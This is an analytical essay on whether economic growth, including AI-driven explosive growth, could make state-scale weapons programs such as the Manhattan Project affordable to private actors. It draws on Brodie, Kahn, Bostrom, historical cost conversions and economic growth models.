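# Economic growth and the falling relative cost of state-scale weapons programs

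## The argument and where it came from

Some weapons, most clearly nuclear weapons, have so far belonged only to governments. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), nine states had nuclear weapons, and no group outside a government was known to have ever had them. Treaties, secrecy, and scarce materials and skill help explain this, as does the high cost of building the weapons. A state-scale program is a weapons project whose cost, workforce and facilities have so far been within reach only of national governments.

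The relative cost of a weapons program is its price divided by the resources of the actor paying for it, so it falls when the price drops or the payer gets richer. The argument examined here is about payers getting richer. If the world economy keeps growing, and especially if artificial intelligence makes it grow several times faster than it does now, then firms, groups and perhaps individuals will command sums that only states command today. More of them could then afford weapons that only states have had, and the more actors that have such weapons, the likelier it is that one of them would use one. Growth would therefore make a catastrophe more probable even if no one invented a new way to cause one.

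### The five premises

Laid out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The resources of non-state actors will grow greatly.
2. The price of a state-scale program will not rise in step with those resources, and may fall.
3. Money is a main constraint on such programs.
4. Among many actors able to pay, some will want to.
5. Protection and monitoring will not improve fast enough to cancel the effect.

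Only the ratio of private wealth to price matters for access to these weapons. If private wealth stagnates, or the gains from AI go mostly to governments, growth gives nobody new access, although a large enough fall in price still could. If prices keep pace with wealth, a company that is a hundred times richer is no closer to affording a program that costs a hundred times more. This is a real possibility, because goods whose production improves slowly tend to become relatively more expensive as the rest of the economy grows more productive (the Baumol effect). Very fast growth could still make up for a rising price.

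If any of the other three fails, nothing else on the list can make up for it. If something other than money holds would-be builders back, such as a lack of materials or of tacit knowledge (skill that people learn by practice and can hardly pass on in writing), rich builders will fail for the same reasons as poor ones. Extra wealth then produces few new capable actors, meaning actors who could both pay for a program and carry it out. If no capable actor wants such a weapon, nobody will build one, however many could. If protection and monitoring improve quickly enough, fewer attempts may succeed than before, even if more are made.

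### From the first atomic budgets to Kahn's price ladder

People were arguing about the price of the bomb within months of Hiroshima. Walter Baker, a vice-president of General Electric, argued that only the United States had the wealth, materials and industry to make one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for the audience's grandchildren. The strategist Bernard Brodie disagreed with both men. In a February 1946 draft for *The Absolute Weapon*, his book with Wolfers and other colleagues, he wrote that the money cost was "no barrier" to "any nation worthy the name".

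Brodie thought the American outlay of two billion dollars was small for a weapon of such power and overstated what anyone else would have to spend. The Americans had paid wartime prices, put speed ahead of economy, and pursued five production processes at once because any of them might have failed. A country that had only read the official American account, published in August 1945, could pick one process and reach a comparable output for less than half the money. Time magazine compared the American outlay to about two weeks of the country's war spending. Brodie expected powers other than Britain and Canada to be making bombs in quantity within five to ten years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

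Brodie was writing about nations, but he compared the price with the buyer's means, and he used the price a follower would pay, while others used the pioneer's. The growth argument applies the same reasoning to smaller buyers. Brodie also considered how a country could protect itself from smuggled bombs. The chemist Harold Urey had reportedly warned that an enemy could leave bombs in the baggage rooms of twenty American railway stations. Brodie replied that if two or three bombs were smuggled into the country, the police would probably find the fourth or fifth. He added that if such sabotage became practical, the Federal Bureau of Investigation would become the first line of national defence, and civil liberties would be restricted more than democracies had ever accepted in peacetime.

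In his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them, so the danger comes with technological power itself. Nielsen (2024) quotes the essay at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*.

In his 1965 book *On Escalation*, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn linked the danger from "doomsday machines", devices that could destroy the world, to how much they cost. The historian Alex Wellerstein reproduces the passage in *Doomsday on the Cheap* (2013).

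| Price (1965 dollars) | Who could pay | Kahn's prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Practically anyone | Destruction is almost inevitable; the only question is whether it takes minutes or years |
| Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Determined blackmailers, and psychopaths with substantial means | Still hopeless |
| Several million to tens of millions | A limited number of people and organisations | Greatly changed, but very dark |
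| 10 to 100 times more than that | Fewer still | Better by an order of magnitude |
| 10 to 100 billion | Only the largest nations | Little direct effect on international relations |

If the machine cost ten dollars, Kahn could conceive of only one remedy, a disciplined and absolutist elite with a complete monopoly on the relevant knowledge, and he doubted that even this would last. At the highest price, he saw two reasons for calm: hardly anyone had the money, and the project would be so spectacular that no state was likely to build the machine before a crisis. Once a crisis had begun, nobody could improvise one. The figure of 10 to 100 billion dollars was Kahn's guess in 1960 for a machine whose exact form he declined to predict. Wellerstein multiplies it by roughly ten to convert it to 2013 prices.

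None of these prognoses is based on data. The ladder is still useful for its reasoning that the danger depends on how many people can pay, and that this number drops steeply as the price rises. Kahn wrote that the number of people with access to millions was "presently" limited, and the growth argument is about what happens when it no longer is.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery, and works through what Szilard could have done about it.

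Szilard cannot keep the secret, because he can persuade colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why. A government ban on nuclear physics works little better, because some of the expelled physicists would guess the reason for it and scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. Confiscating the ingredients would mean abolishing glass and electricity. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who want to see what happens destroy cities. The survivors end up living under constant surveillance and harsh punishment or, in the worse outcome, in a society that has decayed until nobody can put a bomb together. Bostrom concludes that we were lucky, because nobody knew beforehand that real nuclear weapons would be hard to make.

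Bostrom draws the vulnerable world hypothesis from this "easy nukes" case. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot reliably watch and stop every individual or small group, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Human motives also vary widely enough to include an "apocalyptic residual", the few actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true,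 but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and sees far stronger policing, including surveillance, and global governance as the solution.

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, which is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not qualify. But if the same five people could spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to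 destroy civilization, and Bostrom would expect that to happen within a few years.

Bostrom uses a statistical argument to get from "easy" to "likely". For any destructive act, he argues, a randomly chosen person has some small chance of being motivated to commit it, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge or greed. If each of N capable actors has an independent chance p of being such a person, the chance that there is at least one among them is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand capable actors and 63 per cent for a million. No one knows p, and the chances are not independent, since people imitate one another. Bostrom thinks imitation makes matters worse, because everybody would have the idea after the first attack.

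### The same danger without a discovery

In Bostrom's story, a discovery makes the weapon easy enough for ordinary people to build, and wealth plays no part. Under the growth argument, the weapon stays just as hard to build, but people become rich enough to build it.

If an actor's wealth grows a thousandfold, a program priced at 10 billion dollars becomes as affordable to it as a 10 million dollar program is now. Ten billion dollars was the safest of the prices Kahn considered, and at 10 million he called the world's prospects very dark. A thousandfold increase takes about 234 years at growth of 3 per cent a year, and about 26 years at 30 per cent, the rate usually meant by "explosive growth". Both figures assume that the actor's wealth grows as fast as the economy and that the program's price stays constant.

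Technical progress can lower costs much faster than that. Wellerstein points out that the cost of sequencing a human genome also fell by a factor of a thousand, from around 10 million dollars to about 10,000, in four years. Sequencing DNA is not the same as building a weapon, and Wellerstein notes that making a virus from scratch still took an expert with about a decade of related work. Even explosive growth would therefore be a slower way to make weapons cheap. Growth deserves separate study because it doesn't depend on lucky discoveries, and because it would lower the relative cost of every program whose price rose more slowly than the economy.

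The two routes also differ in who gets the weapon first. Easy nukes would arm everyone at once, including the poorest fanatic, whereas growth would start with the richest. In 2013 Wellerstein already thought that a few multinational corporations could probably build a nuclear weapon if governments let them use the technology freely; billionaires and well-funded movements would come later, and ordinary people last if at all. The early entrants are few, publicly known and have a lot to lose. For them N is small and p is not the figure for a person picked at random, so Bostrom's statistical step is weak until the economy has grown a great deal.

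The high cost of a weapons program also makes it easier to detect. Wellerstein observes that nuclear weapons require serious infrastructure, so others can spot the factories, which makes the weapons fairly easy to regulate. Kahn makes a similar point when he remarks on the spectacular character of a doomsday project. A discovery like the one Bostrom imagines would remove both the expense and the visible plant. Growth makes a ten-billion-dollar plant more affordable but doesn't make it smaller. The plant might stand out less in an economy full of such plants, but that is a weaker claim, and the growth argument has to rely on it.

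The wording of the vulnerable world hypothesis probably covers the growth case, because Bostrom refers to "a set of capabilities" and counts organisational techniques and institutional designs as technology. However, his examples measure ease by the number of people, the skill and the time required, never by money. The physicist Michael Nielsen comes closer to including money. He defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple and inexpensive recipe for catastrophe that a small group with a typical education and typical resources could follow. A procedure that falls outside this definition only because it is too expensive could come to meet it as typical resources grow, even if none of its steps changed.

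Nielsen also suspects that people disagree about catastrophic technology because their professions give them different intuitions. Physicists and chemists have a sense of how much undiscovered potential matter holds, which economists mostly lack. This difference matters less for the growth argument, because the weapons it concerns already exist and economists are well placed to judge whether a firm will be able to afford one.

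Nuclear weapons are expensive for reasons other than the energy they release. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen calculates that electricity equal to one kiloton of explosive yield would cost about 50,000 dollars. An American B83 bomb cost about 8,000 dollars per kiloton in 2023 prices, according to a Brookings estimate that includes research and testing. But the United States had already been building bombs for decades. A newcomer has to pay the entry cost, which is everything that must be spent before the first working weapon exists, and no private actor has ever done so.

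### Recent versions, and Hanson's doubt

The economist Tyler Cowen, one of the best-known advocates of growth, shares part of the worry. His book *Stubborn Attachments* argues for maximising sustainable growth. In an interview about the book, the *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen said he worried most that an equal amount of destructive power could become more portable. This need not involve a new technology; a nuclear weapon, or something like it, could become much cheaper. This is the cheap-destruction argument, although in the interview Cowen discusses only the falling price, not richer buyers.

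Cowen was less sure that willing actors would emerge. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people expected a steady series of small, cheap attacks, which did not happen. Attackers were not even using the destructive power already available to them, perhaps because they rarely had competence, motivation, coherence and a base to work from all at once. But Cowen also said he had asked friends how long it would take for somebody to destroy a city if any single person could do it by willing it for five minutes. He thought nobody knew, and that nobody should be optimistic.

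MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add AI to the argument. They expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and an industrial boom to follow. Their discussion of destructive technologies covers both falling prices and economic growth. Cheaper and more flexible gene synthesis would reduce the expertise and resources needed to make a biological weapon, while states' nuclear arsenals could grow by about the same factor as the industrial base, without any new ideas. They also think a non-state actor could build an automated military from scratch, and that a company at the technological frontier could do so very quickly. They conclude that the yearly risk of global catastrophe would be significantly higher for many years, and add that the same progress would produce protective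 technology. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay posted to an online forum, concentrates on price, arguing that AI can design cheap and highly lethal weapons and that the AI itself keeps getting cheaper.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on *Overcoming Bias* from November 2018, soon after Bostrom's paper came out, Hanson noted that many people in technology say it is getting easier for small groups to do great damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these. The post also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, who had plotted a standard index of the theoretical lethality of weapons.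 The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

These points only partly counter the growth argument, which does not require destruction to become cheaper. Even if a dollar buys about as much lethality in a rifle as in a bomb, a buyer with a thousand times the money would get something like a thousand times the lethality, as long as prices held. The need for support teams is a better objection, since their wages would rise with everyone else's unless machines took over the work. Kelly's claim concerns a person working alone, but wealth helps a person with a large project mainly by letting them hire others.

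Hanson's point about the missing data series is harder to answer. Incomes have been rising for two centuries. If greater wealth by itself put mass destruction into more hands, one might expect some sign of it by now, and Hanson has found none. A defender of the argument can reply that an actor who can afford nine-tenths of a state-scale program has no weapon, so the record should stay flat until someone can afford a whole one. That is a fair reply, but it means that the flat record fits both views and the defender has no trend to offer as evidence. Until someone reaches that threshold, analysts can still measure how far the cost of a program exceeds the means of those who might pay for it.

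## How to measure a program's cost against wealth

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, had cost $1,889,604,000 by the end of 1945, according to the accounts in Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). Judging who could pay for such a program now requires converting that sum into present-day terms, and the usual methods give results that differ by a factor of five or more.

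### One sum, several yardsticks

The economic historians Officer and Williamson argue in *Explaining the Measures of Worth* that the right conversion depends on the question. Their example of a large project is the Empire State Building, which cost 41 million dollars in 1931. In 2011 dollars, that was about 507 million by the GDP deflator (a price index covering everything an economy produces), 2.15 billion by the pay of production workers, and 8.1 billion as a share of national output. The results differ because pay rises faster than prices as people become more productive, and total output rises faster still because the population also grows. These differences grow over time, and MeasuringWorth's *Defining Measures of Worth* reports differences of up to 2,000 times for sums from 1800.

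*Has EUV development cost more than the Manhattan Project?* (Hutcheson, 2010) compares the two costs because people in the chip industry often said that a new kind of chip-printing machine had cost more than the bomb. Hutcheson, a semiconductor analyst, converted the Manhattan Project's cost, rounded to $2 billion, into $31.6 billion using consumer prices and $281 billion using share of GDP. Hutcheson preferred the second figure because the project was a government effort that had nothing to do with consumer goods.

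Both results are too high, because Hutcheson treated the money as if the government had spent it all in 1940. Monthly figures from the official history by Hewlett and Anderson, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), show that about four-fifths of the wartime spending fell in 1944 and 1945. By then the American economy was more than twice as large in money terms as in 1940, so each dollar was a much smaller share of it. Dividing each year's spending by that year's output and adding the results gives about 0.9 per cent of one year's output, or roughly 130 billion dollars in the economy of 2010. Dating the money to 1944 also lowers the consumer-price figure, to about 25 billion dollars. The output-based figure is then about five times the consumer-price figure, down from nine times.

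The choice of price index affects the estimate of a program's cost. For government projects, Officer and Williamson prefer the GDP deflator to consumer prices, which track household purchases such as groceries and rent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) put the cost to the end of 1946 at 2.2 billion dollars, or 22 billion in 2008 prices, which is about what the deflator gives. The Brookings nuclear weapons cost study converted the 1.89 billion into 21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. It multiplied by 11.4, while the Congressional Research Service multiplied by only ten, even though prices rose between 1996 and 2008. Wellerstein used an index of production workers' pay because most of the work was construction, and got about 30 billion in 2012 dollars.

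The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year at 0.4 per cent of GDP and 1 per cent of federal spending. It dates the peak to 1946, but the monthly figures show that spending peaked in 1944, when the project spent 939 million dollars. Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that 0.4 per cent of American output is now about 122 billion dollars a year.

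One can also count labour instead of money. Wellerstein found in a once-secret personnel report that the Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Because turnover was high, it had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945. Neither number measures how much work they did, but Wellerstein reached the second by assuming that the project replaced about 17 per cent of its workforce every month. At that rate, 485,000 hires imply roughly 175,000 to 240,000 person-years, depending on how many people were still employed at the end. Labour is also easy to compare across countries because it requires no exchange rate. Wellerstein mentions estimates that the Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people.

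| Yardstick | The Manhattan Project in later terms | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 31.6 billion dollars of 2010, or about 25 billion if dated to 1944 | How much household consumption would the money have bought? |
| GDP deflator | 22 billion dollars of 2008 (spending to the end of 1946) | What other goods and services did the government give up? |
| Production workers' pay | 30 billion dollars of 2012 | What would the project cost if it still took as much labour? |
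| Share of national output | 281 billion dollars of 2010, or about 130 billion if matched year by year | How heavily did the project weigh on the country? |
| Labour | About 200,000 person-years | How large an organisation did it take? |

Prices and wages are a better guide than share of output to who could afford a program. A buyer has to pay for steel, electricity and staff, and the bill does not grow just because the economy has. Hutcheson's preferred measure, share of output, works well for comparing national efforts, but carrying that share forward assumes that the project would have grown with the economy. A figure of 20 to 30 billion dollars is therefore a more sensible starting point than one in the hundreds of billions, although it is still only a conversion of what the Americans paid, and nobody starting today would build the same plants in the same way.

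### Entry cost, the next bomb and the square mile

People have called nuclear weapons both ruinously expensive and alarmingly cheap, and both descriptions can be true because they refer to different costs. The cost of each additional weapon is usually far lower than the entry cost. A third measure, cost per unit of damage, compares the weapon with other ways of destroying the same target.

The Manhattan Project's total was mostly entry cost. Wellerstein, again using Hewlett and Anderson, attributes 73 per cent of it to plant and 27 per cent to operations, and describes the project as building a production system more than building three bombs. The total excludes the means of delivery. Wellerstein roughly estimates that the B-29 fleet cost 2.5 billion dollars to build, more than the whole bomb project, although only a few dozen of the aircraft were modified to carry atomic bombs.

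Entry costs are also hard to know in advance. When the science administrator Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt to approve the expanded project in December 1942, he guessed that it would cost $400 million. The final bill was five times that (Wellerstein 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). The Congressional Research Service cites an even lower original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The American government could absorb the overrun, and secrecy kept most of Congress from asking about it. A private builder with only enough money for Bush's estimate would have run out with four-fifths of the bill still to pay. As Brodie pointed out, a follower has more to go on than a pioneer, so its overrun might be smaller, but anyone comparing a program's price with an actor's wealth should still leave a wide margin for overruns.

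Brookings calculates the price of a single bomb by dividing the spending up to August 1945, 20 billion dollars in 1996 prices, by the four devices the project had produced, which gives five billion each. This average would have fallen quickly if the plants had kept running. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the bombs were designed, thought that with the existing plants a further bomb should come to cost about one million dollars. If he was right, the first bomb cost nearly two thousand times as much as a later one. His estimate is difficult to check because, as Wellerstein says, hardly anyone at the time kept track of what a single bomb cost.

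Oppenheimer compared the cost of atomic and ordinary bombing in testimony to a Senate committee in December 1945, reprinted by the bookseller Ptak (2019). Oppenheimer had seen a figure of ten dollars for delivering one pound of ordinary explosive to the enemy. An atomic bomb was equivalent to about 10,000 tons, or 20 million pounds, which would have cost 200 million dollars to deliver. Without revealing the price, Oppenheimer said that an atomic bomb and the equipment for delivering it cost far less than this. The saving was more than a hundredfold for the same tonnage, but only ten- to a hundredfold for the same area destroyed, because a single large explosion wastes much of its force at the centre. The saving also depends on wanting to destroy a large area, and Oppenheimer noted that nobody would use an atomic bomb to knock out three houses.

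General H. H. Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, made the point more vividly in an essay for Masters and Way's *One World or None* (1946). According to Time's *World War III Preview*, Arnold believed that the B-29s of the Twentieth Air Force, which had bombed Japan for over a year, could have done all of it in one day with 200 million dollars' worth of atomic bombs. Destruction from the air, Arnold wrote, had become "too cheap and easy". Yet in an official report a few months before, Arnold had stressed how much each atomic bomb cost and concluded that nearly every one had to reach its target. In the report, Arnold was dividing the cost of the whole project among a handful of bombs. The essay's figure of 200 million dollars makes sense only if somebody has already paid for the plants.

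*William Shockley on the Economics of the "Atomic Bomb Art"* (Ptak, 2008) describes a memorandum in which the physicist calculated in late 1945 that atomic bombing cost about 600,000 dollars per square mile destroyed, compared with 6.5 million for ordinary bombing. Shockley expected the cost of atomic bombing to fall another tenfold. He concluded that the low cost would let small nations do great damage, and that one day a single individual might be able to destroy the world.

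This conclusion does not follow from cost per square mile. A small nation gets the low price only after paying for the plants, so the low price is irrelevant to a nation that cannot afford them. The entry cost is therefore the relevant measure for the growth argument, because it determines who can have such a weapon at all. The cost of further weapons determines how many each owner can build, and an actor who wants only one saves nothing when it falls. Cost per unit of damage matters to someone choosing between weapons, but Wellerstein warns that atomic bombs lose much of their advantage once one adds the cost of the missiles and aircraft that carry them, which made up most of American spending on nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

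### The formula

Relative cost can now be written as

r = C / W

where C is the entry cost of the program and W the resources of the actor who would pay for it. People use the same measure for ordinary purchases. In MeasuringWorth's *A Beginner's Guide to Choosing the Best Deflator*, a Model T Ford costs a worker nearly two years' wages, which is a relative cost of nearly 2 with a year's wages as W. Inflation drops out of the ratio as long as C and W are in money of the same year.

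The growth rate of r is the growth rate of C minus the growth rate of W. The subtraction is close enough for small yearly percentages, but for large ones it has to use logarithms. If W grows by a fraction w each year and C by a fraction c, the time for r to fall by a factor of F is

t = ln F / [ln(1 + w) − ln(1 + c)]

A person with 30 billion dollars would have to spend all of it on a program that costs 30 billion, about Wellerstein's figure for the Manhattan Project, so r is 1. A program costing 300 million would take one per cent of that wealth, so r is 0.01. The table gives the number of years until r for the large program falls a hundredfold, making it as affordable as the small one is now.

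| Yearly growth of the actor's wealth | Price falls 10% a year | Price constant | Price rises 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 34 years | 156 years | 472 years |
| 10% | 23 years | 48 years | 61 years |
| 30% | 12.5 years | 18 years | 19 years |

At today's rates of growth, the wait until a program's cost falls to a given share of wealth depends mostly on how its price changes. Compared with a constant price, a rise of 2 per cent a year triples the wait, and a fall of 10 per cent a year cuts it to less than a quarter. At 30 per cent growth, the same price changes shift the date by only a few years.

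The last column is probably too favourable to the growth argument. If the Baumol effect makes some of what a program needs more expensive, those prices would rise much faster than 2 per cent in a boom of 30 per cent. Suppose that a tenth of the program's price keeps pace with the actor's wealth while the other nine-tenths stay constant. Then r can never fall below a tenth of its starting value, however rich the actor becomes. For r to fall a hundredfold, the part that keeps pace must initially be less than one per cent of the price. A few items whose prices rise with wealth could therefore limit how far r falls, unless the builder found a way to do without them.

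Net worth is an imperfect measure of W. Most of a billionaire's wealth is in shares, which lose value if sold in a hurry, and a company cannot spend its own stock market value. A better measure is the amount an actor could spend over the years a program takes without anyone's approval, but this is harder to find out.

Even with net worth, the way dollars from different years are compared can reverse the result. MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* compares John D. Rockefeller, who had 1.4 billion dollars at his death in 1937, with Warren Buffett, who had 62 billion in the late 2000s. As a share of the economy, Rockefeller's fortune corresponded to 215 billion, so he was much more powerful by that measure. But his fortune would have covered only about three-quarters of the Manhattan Project, an r of about 1.3. Using the Congressional Research Service's figure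 of 22 billion dollars for the project, Buffett's r was about 0.35, so he could have paid for it nearly three times over. He could not have paid for it if its price had grown with the whole economy, to around 130 billion.

If the price-based figure is roughly right, the richest private individuals passed the threshold of r = 1 years ago. This counts against the explanation that no private individual has built a bomb because none could afford to. The explanation might still hold if a private builder would have to pay far more than the converted American total. That is possible, because the American government could commandeer materials and had no police force trying to stop it.

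### If everyone's wealth doubles

Suppose the wealth of every person, firm and government doubles while prices stay the same. Then r halves for every would-be attacker, and anyone who previously had between half and all of a program's price can now afford it. How many people this adds depends on how unequal wealth is. Large fortunes roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people with more than a given sum falls as a fixed power of that sum. With an exponent of 1.5, a common estimate for the very rich, doubling all fortunes multiplies the number of people above any high threshold by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

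The defender's budget has also doubled, and at constant prices it buys twice as many inspectors and detectors. But there are now 2.8 times as many potential payers, so if the defender has to watch each of them separately, it has about 30 per cent less to spend on each. After a hundredfold rise in wealth, there would be a thousand times as many potential payers and a hundred times the budget, leaving a tenth as much for each. The amount available for each falls whenever the exponent is above 1, until most people are over the threshold and the number of potential payers can hardly grow any more. Spending on something that protects everybody at once, such as control over a scarce material, does not have to be divided among potential payers.

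Assuming constant prices overstates what each side can buy as it gets richer. If wages double along with wealth, the defender's larger budget pays for no more inspectors than before, and the attacker can hire no more engineers. The doubling then helps whichever side depends less on human labour. It also cuts the attacker's cost per dollar of damage by about half, because a square mile of a city that has become twice as rich contains about twice as much property, while the cost per life stays the same.

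A contest between a given attacker and the government depends on a different ratio, the attacker's resources divided by the defender's. If both double, the ratio stays the same, so a billionaire who could not outspend the police before still cannot, even though the program now costs half as much relative to the billionaire's fortune. The ratio changes only when private wealth and public revenue grow at different rates.

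## How rich AI could make private actors

The first premise, that non-state actors will become much richer, depends on whether AI can raise economic growth to anywhere near 30 per cent a year and on who would own the extra output.

### Machines that build more machines

A company today can turn its profits into more machines, but it cannot produce more workers to run them. Once every worker has plenty of equipment, each further machine adds less to output. AI and robots that could do nearly all human work would remove this limit, because factories could then produce the workers too. Part of each year's output would go into more factories, chips and robots, which would raise the next year's output and allow still more investment.

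Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the case for such growth and nine objections to it. They measure the 30 per cent against the highest earlier level of world output, so that recovery from a crash does not count as explosive growth. In their first model, output is

Y = A K^β

where K is the stock of machines, including those that do human work, A is the level of technology, and β is how strongly output responds to more machines. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. Research raises A, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. Growth keeps accelerating if β plus the long-run response of technology to research effort comes to more than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take that response to be about 0.32, from an estimate for the United States by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. So β only has to exceed 0.68, and growth could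 accelerate even if extra machines brought clearly diminishing returns.

They use their second model, which leaves out technological progress, to work out how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to become explosive. They estimate that an AI worker would cost roughly 15,000 dollars at 2023 prices if it needs about as much computation as a human brain seems to perform. At that cost, output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year if the economy invested at least a fifth of its output, as Western countries have done in the past. If AI needs ten times as much computation, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though the price of hardware has been halving about every two and a half years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

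MacAskill and Moorhouse call the physical side of the process an industrial explosion. Power stations and high-tech factories now take one to three years to build, not counting permits, though Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in ten months. Suppose automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them do so while the rest make other things. The stock of factories then grows by 75 per cent every two years, or about 32 per cent a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth. If copying took three years, the rate would drop to about 21 per cent.

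MacAskill and Moorhouse think that robots could multiply faster than this. A $100,000 robot working around the clock could replace about five people who each earn $50,000 a year, and would pay for itself within six months. The payback could be this quick only while robots are scarce, because the going rate for such work would fall as robots took over more of it.

In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman estimates how far the expansion could go on Earth. Capturing 5 to 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet would give everyone alive about a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. With hardware as efficient as biology, one person's share could power 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI, or else 10,000 human-sized robots. Shulman values the AI work at more than 50 billion dollars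 a year per person, at today's pay of 100 dollars an hour for skilled people. (The exact product is nearer 44 billion.)

Hours of labour are a better measure here than dollars, because skilled work would not cost 100 dollars an hour if it were that abundant. Fifty thousand AI workers working nonstop would do about 220,000 ordinary working years of labour each year, while the entire Manhattan Project took about 200,000. An average person's share of the economy would therefore include about as much labour each year as the project used in total. But Shulman's figure is a physical upper limit divided equally among everyone, not a forecast that the economy will reach that limit or be shared equally.

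### The work that machines cannot do

Many economists doubt that growth would come close to 30 per cent, because an economy needs many kinds of work and plenty of one kind cannot replace another. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the slowest tasks are "weak links" that hold back everything else. Suppose that machines do a share s of the economy's work, measured by cost, in unlimited amounts. Output then rises by a factor of

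(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which means not easily. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2 per cent at most for any σ up to one half. Unlimited cognitive work of every kind, which they count as a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth.

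In a similar calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu find that output rises a hundredfold if machines take over 90 per cent of tasks and σ is one half. The formula above gives only a tenfold rise, because it leaves the amount of other work unchanged, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu move all the labour and equipment freed by automation into the remaining tenth of tasks. With σ at 0.3, the same automation yields a 27-fold gain if the freed resources move and a 2.7-fold gain if they don't. Much of the dispute over explosive growth is therefore about how badly the last human tasks would hold up the others and how quickly displaced people could move into those tasks. Nobody has measured either for an economy of this kind.

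Growth is still slow in Jones and Tonetti's full model, where workers do move. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. They also try an extreme case in which machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If even 3 per cent of tasks are of this kind, growth eventually falls to about half a per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. Their examples of such tasks include looking after a confused patient at night and rewiring an old building.

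The two sides agree on more than their numbers suggest. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect the last tasks to be the most valuable, so that a steady pace of automation would bring slow growth for a long time and very fast growth at the end. The two sides disagree about how soon that end will come, or whether it will come at all. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), runaway growth appears when the economy accumulates both data and machines, while either alone gives only finite growth. But the model treats all tasks as alike, so it leaves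 out much of what worries the sceptics.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticizes the models used to predict explosive growth. Small changes in parameters such as β turn ordinary growth into explosive growth, and nobody knows whether values estimated today would hold in an economy run by machines. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but customers tire of pizza and want hamburgers, which better ways of making pizza don't help produce. The essay predicts a faster but temporary burst of growth. This objection concerns the value of everything people buy, so it has less force against the growth argument, which requires only that some actors can command a great deal of industrial capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same distinction, saying that their industrial explosion concerns factories and goods, which could multiply even if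 measured output did not.

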